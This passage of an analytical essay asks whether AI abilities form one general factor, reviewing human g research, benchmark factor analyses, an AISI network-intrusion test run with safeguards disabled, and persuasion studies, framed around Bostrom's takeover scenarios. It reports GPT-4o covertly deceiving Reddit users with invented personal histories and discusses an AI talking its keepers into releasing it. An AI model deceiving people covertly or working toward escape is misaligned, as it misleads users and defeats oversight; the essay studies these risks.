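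Studies of particular skills give similar figures. Baker, Peterson and colleagues (2014) pooled results from 3,583 people who took a test of reading mental states from pictures of eyes, and found that scores correlated with intelligence at 0.24.

The true relationship may be somewhat stronger than these figures indicate. Most of the studies that Bryan and Mayer collected used college students, who vary less in general ability than the whole population, and a narrower range tends to lower correlations. The tests of social intelligence were also rather unreliable, and corrections for that are imperfect.

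Being good with people may not be a single ability, since tests of social and emotional intelligence correlated with each other at only 0.23. The tests also don't measure social manipulation in Bostrom's sense. Someone who can name the emotion in a photograph may be bad at persuading a guard to open a door. The studies show that a person can be far better with things than with people, but they don't show how often a brilliant scientist would make a good politician.

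### Beyond human minds

g describes how members of a group differ from one another. A person has a height even if nobody else exists, but a person's g is only a position relative to other people who took the same tests. Data from people therefore can't tell us how abilities go together in a mind that is far outside the human range. Strong arms and strong legs tend to go together in people, but a crane can lift far more than any weightlifter and cannot take a step.

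The correlations may also depend on what all the test-takers had in common. They all had human brains, and each person's abilities developed alongside one another during childhood. In the mutualism model, abilities help one another to the same degree in everyone. A mind whose abilities developed without helping one another would be like the first simulation, in which the scores were uncorrelated. Thomson's theory has a similar implication, because a machine could do arithmetic and play chess with two programs that had nothing in common.

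Among humans, the pattern is very widespread. The Psychologist describes a study by Warne and Burningham of test results from non-Western countries. At least three quarters of the datasets produced a single factor in the first round of analysis, and all but one of the rest did in the second. On average, the first factor explained almost half the variation, about as much as in Western samples. But finding a general factor in each dataset does not prove that it is the same factor every time.

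That problem is worse between species. Researchers have reported general factors in other primates, mice, dogs and some birds, which typically account for about 40 per cent of the variation. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, it is unclear whether the mechanisms are alike across species. Animals may do well mainly by learning which things go together, while people are more likely to work out rules. Similar percentages in mice and people may therefore have different causes.

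Bostrom's doubts about an AI's IQ score apply to other human tests too. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that such tests assume the test-taker has not memorised thousands of books or large parts of the internet. A high mark in a law exam is good evidence that a human candidate can reason about an unfamiliar case, because nobody could memorise enough answers to pass without understanding any law. It is weaker evidence that a model can, because the model might have memorised enough to pass that way. Researchers can look for a general factor among AI systems, but they can't infer one from the g found in humans.

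### The problem of weighting

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more basic objection to measuring intelligence on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider a system more generally intelligent if it can achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments. There are enormous numbers of goals and environments, so anyone who wants a single score has to decide how to group them and how much each group counts. They argue that any such choice is arbitrary. A system that scores 3.56 under "Model X" will score very differently under some equally plausible "Model Y".

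Suppose one system scores 95 for chemistry and 40 for negotiation, and another scores 70 for both. If the two subjects count equally, the first system averages 67.5 and the second is more intelligent. If chemistry counts for 70 per cent, the first averages 78.5 and is more intelligent. The systems are the same in both cases, and we could not work out which weights to use by testing them further.

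Using people as the standard doesn't avoid the difficulty. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes, which presumably also have general intelligence, shouldn't be the standard instead. Humans learn languages easily but are slow at arithmetic and can hold very little in working memory. They also need a particular environment, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. A test of tasks that people find important will make human intelligence look general.

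The more strongly the abilities correlate, the less the choice of weights matters. If every system that was better at chemistry was also better at negotiation, any set of weights would rank the systems in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information when the correlations are weak. They draw partly on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have a variety of specific intellectual abilities rather than one all-purpose mechanism.

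Gardner's theory supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case less than they suggest. Bryan and Mayer report that correlations between different mental abilities have averaged about 0.3 to 0.5, too high for fully independent abilities and too low for a single one. Van der Maas and colleagues produced something like Gardner's independent intelligences in their simulation only when they weakened the positive effects that different groups of abilities had on each other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is stronger for machines, which have no shared biology or childhood to make their abilities develop together.

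They call AI a "strange intelligence" because they expect it to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar to us, sometimes within a single domain. One of their examples is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can make it misidentify an object by altering the picture in ways no person would notice. Some critics concluded that such programs had never learned to recognise objects, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Humans also fail in bizarre ways, as with optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

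Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that neither a ridiculous mistake nor an excellent score on an IQ test shows how capable a system is overall.

### Savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls an AI a "savant system" if it far exceeds people in some abilities and falls well short of them in others. The name comes from savant syndrome, in which someone with a cognitive or developmental disability has an extraordinary skill, such as naming the day of the week for any date across several centuries. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the concept because of the stereotypes attached to it.

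Human savants are consistent with the positive manifold, since a general tendency allows exceptions. They show that a person can have an extraordinary ability without the abilities that usually accompany it, but not that this is common.

Schneider's main concern is that people may be waiting for the wrong warning sign, because many expect AI to become roughly humanlike before it becomes superintelligent. A chatbot that already knows more facts than any person could go from savant to superintelligence by fixing its weaknesses, without ever resembling a person. It would have to get worse at something to match a normal human profile.

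Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and consider an uneven system much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual tasks. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds have different architectures. This does not follow from the problem of weighting, because a system could outscore people on every test even though there is no correct way to combine the scores. Different architectures may lead to different weaknesses, but a machine could still surpass the best human even in its weakest ability.

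### Better at everything

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay on what he called the myth of a superhuman AI that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that the conclusion does not follow. He gave the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes many skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every professional centre fielder is far better at it than Felten because they are all better than him at every one of those skills.

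Felten's example avoids the problem of weighting. If one system scores 95 for chemistry and 80 for negotiation while another scores 70 for both, the first ranks higher whatever weights we choose. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, with its "virtually all domains", works in nearly the same way. It requires a list of domains but no formula for adding them up.

A reader of Felten's post objected that we know which skills make up centre fielding and can measure them objectively, but this may not be true of intelligence. Capability domains partly answer the objection, because we can define success at hacking or persuasion without a theory of intelligence. We still have to choose which domains to include. If a definition left out physical skills, for instance, a system could count as superior in every domain even if it couldn't tie a shoelace.

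Kelly had four other "heresies", among them that humans do not have general-purpose minds and that intelligence is only one factor in progress. Felten accepted them all for the sake of argument and pointed out that a superintelligence could still exist, since it would only have to outperform us. He expected machines to overtake people in one dimension after another, with no single moment at which they became more intelligent. For a period, perhaps a long one, machines and people would each be better at some things. There is no overall ranking for that period in Felten's example, though a forecaster may not need one if, as Sotala argues, only some of the dimensions matter.

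### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also accept that intelligence is not a single quantity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But they see no reason for AI to get stuck close to the human level. Animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, they point out, and humans still far outclass chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between AI and humans.

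This is a good answer to Kelly because it shows that one kind of mind can be far more capable than another even though intelligence has many dimensions. It also doesn't depend on Felten's requirement of superiority in every skill. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, but people still decide what happens to bats' caves. An AI could likewise have some permanent weaknesses and still be far better than people in the areas that determine who has control.

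We can learn much less from the comparison about whether a mind could have some of these abilities without the others. Humans are better than chimpanzees at science, planning and politics, but with only two species to compare, any abilities in which humans lead will seem linked. The lead might come from one improvement that raised every ability, as Yudkowsky believes, or equally from many smaller adaptations and a culture that built on them, as Ngo suggested.

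There was also no selection pressure to keep these abilities separate, for example by producing an ape that was brilliant at chemistry and helpless at politics. An AI company might try to build a system with that profile, and we can't infer from the gap between humans and chimpanzees whether it would succeed.

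## Do AI systems' test scores rise and fall together?

A comparison between people and chimpanzees involves only two species, but companies have released hundreds of AI models, and researchers have run many of them on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. We can therefore ask, as Spearman did about schoolchildren, whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

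AI systems' test scores do rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten well-known benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for g, the general intelligence factor, in people. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on the models' factor. The implications for separating one ability from another depend on how researchers calculate such figures.

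### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks use different scales, so the researcher first rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model with 1.5 in the coding column is one and a half standard deviations better at coding than the average model in the table. Next, the researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, which gives 66 correlations for twelve benchmarks.

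The third step is to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first principal component, and its variance is its eigenvalue. Each rescaled column has a variance of 1, so twelve columns have a total variance of 12. Dividing the eigenvalue by 12 gives the component's share of that total. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

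Suppose that n tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value, r. The first component then gives them all equal weight. Each test correlates at 1 with itself and at r with the other n − 1, so the eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r, and the first component's share of the variance is:

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found that the largest eigenvalue for twelve benchmarks was 9.53, which is 79.4 per cent of the variance. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation, r, it would be (9.53 − 1)/11, or about 0.78. The real correlations differ from pair to pair, but their average was 0.79, so the simplified case is a good guide.

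We should be careful when comparing percentages from different studies, because using fewer tests makes a general factor look stronger even if the correlations are the same. By the same formula, if tests correlate at 0.5, the first component explains 75 per cent of the variance when there are two tests and 54 per cent when there are twelve.

Even a table of random numbers has a first component, so researchers need a rule for which components to keep. In parallel analysis, they generate many random tables of the same shape and keep a component only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95 per cent of the corresponding random ones. Zhu's first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, well below its threshold of 1.57, so the rule kept one component. But if all the correlations had been equal, the second eigenvalue would have been 0.22 (1 − r). The actual figure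 is about four times that, so there may be further structure too weak to pass the test.

Factor analysis differs slightly from this procedure because it analyses only the variance that tests share, called the "common variance", and leaves out variance specific to a single test. Some studies therefore report a factor's share of the common variance, which can't be compared with a share of the total variance.

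### Five studies and three sources of data

Several of the recent studies took their scores from the same sources, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Haznitrama and colleagues and Zhu both used scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that runs a standard set of tests on models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) both used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used scores collected mainly from companies' technical reports.

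| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of the total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations with complete scores | 12 | First component with 79.4% of the total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 with complete scores, out of 39 | 5, out of 14 | First component with 90% of the total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard | One factor with 72% of the common variance |
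| Hardy and colleagues | More than 4,000 | 6 | A general factor plus one factor per benchmark |

The larger samples also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so they shouldn't be counted as 4,000 separate pieces of evidence. Zhu's sample has a milder version of this problem. Its 96 configurations came from 89 distinct models, because a "configuration" is a model at one reasoning setting and the same model can appear more than once.

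### Is there more than one factor?

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures, using models' answers to individual questions. In the table, misfit measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions. The last column gives the chance that the structure ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, in data that was not used to fit the structure. Guessing would score 0.5.

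| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the rest | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability explains everything the questions share | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | A general ability makes the benchmark abilities correlate | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Benchmark abilities can correlate in any pattern | 0.05 | 0.73 |
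| Bifactor | A general ability, plus an unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark abilities can correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The last structure fits the data best but predicts badly, because it is flexible enough to fit noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor structure, which fits and predicts well. In that structure, a model's score on a mathematics benchmark depends partly on the model's general ability and partly on something specific to that benchmark.

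The specific part may not be the skill the benchmark is named after. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions randomly among the benchmarks, the flexible structures still fitted well, so some of what the questions have in common is shared across benchmarks with different labels.

Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. Zhu cites one study that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to researchers not meeting the method's preconditions, which include a diverse enough set of tests. Psychologists needed decades to build such a set for people.

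The number of factors can also depend on the assumed relationship between ability and scores. Standard factor analysis assumes a straight line, so equal gains in ability add equal numbers of points. Real scores follow something closer to an S-shaped curve, flattening near the level of guessing and again near 100 per cent. Kearns fitted a model with such a curve that also included each system's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The result was three main factors, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the common variance, instead of one dominant factor with 72 per cent. The first was strongest on tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third on tasks that require keeping track of several steps.

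Kearns concludes that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size, but a version of the analysis that used the curve and left out size produced almost the same split: 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the information about size. A similar transformation had the opposite effect in Zhu's data, where it raised the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 91.8 per cent. The number of factors in AI systems' scores is therefore still unsettled, although all these datasets show a strong positive manifold.

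### Predicting a missing score

A forecaster may care less about the number of factors than about how well a model's scores on eleven tests predict its score on the twelfth.

Zhu tried this with four "economic" benchmarks to find out whether they measure anything that exam-style benchmarks miss, and fixed the hypotheses before looking at the data. Economic benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that require software tools. For example, GDPval tests professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench tests tasks done through a computer's command line.

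In the first test, Zhu removed the effect of release date from every score and checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They did not, and parallel analysis again kept only one factor.

In the second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted the scores on it from the other eleven, first using each model's average score and then using three factors. The average alone explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81 per cent. Using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055), which is a small improvement but unlikely to be chance.

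The structural test found one dimension, while the predictive test found useful information beyond a single average. Zhu attributes this to a difference in sensitivity. With only 96 rows, a second factor must be large to pass parallel analysis, whereas the predictive test can detect a slight gain. The extra information wasn't specific to economic work, because the three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks. The predictive result held for the linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

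Even the better predictions were typically wrong by 0.43 standard deviations. That is accurate enough to distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but often not to show which of two similar models is better at office work. The predictions were also easier to make because the eleven visible tests always included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu did not test whether exam-style benchmarks alone could predict all four.

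### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI goes further and gives each model one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

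score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 per cent.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.10 and a slope of 3, the equation predicts a score of 18 per cent for GPT-4 and 84 per cent for GPT-5.

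Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, only about a fifth of the possible combinations of their 179 models and 38 benchmarks (Epoch AI's documentation now lists 41 benchmarks). A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. If one model took tests A and B while another took B and C, the two models can be compared through their scores on B.

The index can't establish that capability is one-dimensional, because its equation assumes so, but its prediction errors show how inaccurate that assumption is. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number explained an average of 81 per cent of the variance. The errors varied by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models did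 worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham found the same pattern in a principal component analysis of nearly the same data. The first component was general capability. The second, "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and was common in Claude models. A fundamental division between kinds of thinking ought to appear in every company's models, so Claudiness looks more like the result of one company's priorities. That would mean developers can improve at least some abilities more than others by choosing what to work on.

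A single index also has the weighting problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions would be the same. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ because the index's modelling assumptions determine what counts as an equal step. A ten-point gain at the top of the scale need not be the same improvement as a ten-point gain lower down.

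### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has already become weaker, as it should if companies are specialising. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance on five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer's explanation is that companies first relied on the same approach of larger models and more data, then began to specialise in different methods, such as long chains of reasoning, tool use and extra training on code.

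Parallel analysis found exactly one factor in both periods, but two groups of seven models are weak evidence for a historical trend. A later group seemed to show a second factor, but it contained only four models, too few for parallel analysis.

The models' average score on the benchmarks also rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods. When most models score close to full marks, the real differences between their scores shrink, and chance accounts for more of the variation that remains. This would weaken the correlations even if no company had specialised.

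In the paper, HumanEval, a coding test, had a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. This may be weak evidence that the two abilities are separate, because Krakauer accepted correlations based on as few as five models. With five, an observed correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89. MMLU-Pro is also a newer test, so only later models have taken it, and many of those were already good at HumanEval.

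Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain one ability partly at the expense of another, but the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. Because all five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the general factor, removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model's five leftover scores must then add up to about zero, so if one is positive, at least one other must be negative. If the five scores vary equally, their average correlation must be about −1/4, which is almost exactly the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

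The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with coding at 0.53. The tests in each pair share something beyond the general factor, but it is hard to tell what from only 19 models.

### Why the scores move together

Release date may help explain why AI models' scores on different tests rise and fall together, just as age explains why children with bigger feet know more words. A company's 2026 model is usually better than its 2023 model at almost everything, so any table that covers several years will show strong correlations between tests.

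Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing its effect cut the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the true change could have been zero given the uncertainty. Similarly adjusting for release date in Krakauer's data reduced the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

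Scores therefore remain substantially correlated among models of similar age or size. Some of this correlation may come from differences that neither adjustment captures, such as training data quality or developer skill. Hardy and colleagues found that who submitted a model explained about 9 per cent of the variation in scores, twice as much as the model's architecture did.

Adjusting for size could also remove the effect we are looking for, if larger models are better at everything because size improves some machinery that all their abilities share, much as Yudkowsky would expect. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose strongly and consistently with size, while most of the benchmark-specific factors barely changed. This is consistent with shared machinery, but also with the simpler possibility that larger models learn more of everything in their training data.

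Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and they all start by learning to predict what comes next. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, suggest that this shared objective may dominate performance on very different tests. If so, the correlations describe only one way of building AI, and the abilities of systems built another way might correlate differently.

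Companies also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, and they try to do well on all of them. A company that sees a poor mathematics score can add mathematics training before the next release. *General capability* calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that the tests and the systems influence each other. No such process affected the schoolchildren Spearman studied.

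The choice of tests limits the evidence further. Zhu's benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long documents, following instructions and the four kinds of economic task, but have no category for persuasion or long-term strategy. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The general factor therefore includes some skills that matter for technology research, hacking and economic productivity, but we can't assume it extends to social manipulation or planning a campaign against intelligent opponents.

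Scores on less conventional tests sometimes don't rise and fall with scores on other tests. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models that did better on one did not always do better on the other. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an image-based version of Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test in which the test-taker completes a pattern. The models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could still be above 0.6, so this result doesn't prove that there is a separate ability, but it is a reason to try more varied tests.

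### From many models to one

Factor analysis compares models with one another, so it can test whether abilities vary independently, which is the first of the four senses of "separable". The skills that benchmarks cover mostly don't vary independently. Factor analysis can't show what would happen if a developer changed one ability in one model.

Twelve skills could have nothing in common and still correlate strongly across AI systems, if companies had to pay to train each skill separately and some companies were much richer than others. If each company divides its budget equally among the twelve, and budgets account for 78 per cent of the variation in each skill and luck for the rest, every pair of skills will correlate at 0.78. The first component will explain about 80 per cent of the variance, as it did in Zhu's data. But if one company stopped paying for negotiation training, its next model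 would be poor at negotiation and as good as before at the other eleven skills.

The opposite mistake is to overlook an ability that all the others depend on because it doesn't show up in the correlations. If every model in a table reads English equally well, reading scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything, so a factor analysis would give no sign that reading matters. But a model that lost the ability to read would fail every written test.

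Hardy and colleagues come a little closer to measuring the effect of changing one ability. Models trained to follow instructions did much better on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, with an estimated effect of 1.82. They did worse on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of "soft" reasoning, with an estimated effect of −1.03. The first effect was very consistent across repeated analyses, and the second was much less so. Both effects are relative to what a model's general ability would predict, so the second does not necessarily mean that the training lowered MuSR scores. The study also compared different models rather than the same model before and after training, so something else about the instruction-trained models could explain the difference.

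The correlations are most useful for predicting the abilities of the next model that a company builds in the usual way. If that model is much better than its predecessor at mathematics and science, it will probably be better at coding too. They are much less useful for a model whose developers deliberately left something out, because hardly any of the models in these tables were built that way.

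## How uneven are today's systems across the proposed domains?

The benchmarks behind the general factor leave out much of Bostrom's list, including persuasion and long-term strategy. We therefore have to use separate studies of each domain to see how uneven AI systems are across the strategic domains. Some of these studies compare an AI with average people, some with experts, and some with an organisation's defences or products. None uses Bostrom's standard, the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so none could establish that a system has a superpower.

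### Breaking into a hardened network

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

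Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger defences than The Last Ones, a simulation that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete, in April. Zero Energy's designers also did not plant a route for an attacker to find.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three sections, for corporate, management and research work, each with its own accounts and permissions. The model starts without login details, on a computer that can reach the network. To succeed, it must obtain the research section's administrator password in the scrambled form that Windows stores. AISI gave the models this goal and no further guidance.

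GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier simulations.

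Several conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public versions would do when asked. The network had software to detect malicious activity, but no person or AI responded to what it detected. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.

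A misconfigured router gave the models another advantage. AISI had intended them to break into the outward-facing computers first, but the router let them make connections that appeared to come from inside the network and reach the protected services directly. Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that breaking into an organisation is different from starting with a foothold inside it. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

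AISI tested the models against one organisation's defences and not against human hackers, so we can't use the result to rank them among human experts. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He also warns that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

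Evasion seems to be a weakness. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous hacking skills, scores three parts of the domain separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting security flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra got its perfect scores on short tasks that each isolate one skill, and it still failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. Zero Energy tested Astra's two strongest skills but barely tested its weakest, because nobody was monitoring the network. A single score for "hacking" would hide this difference between skills.

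Attackers are already using AI against real organisations. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. Those reports describe tools available in the autumn, whereas Zero Energy shows what the newest models can do without safeguards. Haigh expects freely downloadable models to match the newest models during 2027.

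### Persuading people who agree to talk

The best evidence on social manipulation comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI directly with human experts. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and then rated the policy again. A control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic.

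The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The researchers helped them by letting them choose the policies, paying them for about eight hours of research and offering prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

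| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could also reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance. The researchers estimated the persuasiveness of each of the 275 people in the public, tournament and debater groups, and none scored above the AI's average.

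The AI won largely by writing more. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. Persuading people by making many claims is a narrower skill than Bostrom's social manipulation, which includes modelling people's psychology.

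When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations.

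*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared language models with standard campaign advertisements, which are produced by organisations. In experiments with 19,145 people, the models outperformed the advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Persuading people who have not agreed to listen

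In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single open conversation with a chatbot. The comparison included no human persuaders. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument.

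Campaigns face the same difficulty. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes one that used chatbots to text voters during the 2026 US midterm elections. Only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 targeted voters, that would be 170 to 340 people. If each moved by 12.9 points, as in the laboratory, average opinion among the 100,000 would move by less than 0.05 points.

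Tadepalli also points to AI-made advertisements, on which campaigns spent at least $187 million. According to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), more than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. This is weak evidence about AI's persuasive skill, because the candidates might have lost by more without the advertisements, and a cartoonish video is very different from a conversation.

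Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include winning attention, building relationships and deceiving people, and places current AI between the median person and the median professional, with moderate uncertainty. Laboratory studies may understate what AI can do, because ethical rules limit deception. When researchers from Zurich covertly ran GPT-4o on a Reddit debating forum, it invented personal histories and reached the 98th percentile of users. The same model scored at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, in which contractors rated written arguments.

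Elections are a poor guide to whether a system could talk its keepers into releasing it, as happens in Bostrom's story. The keepers already read what the system writes, so it has their attention, as the AI did in the laboratory. But they may be on their guard, and releasing the system is a far bigger step than changing an opinion about a policy.

### A prediction from 2025

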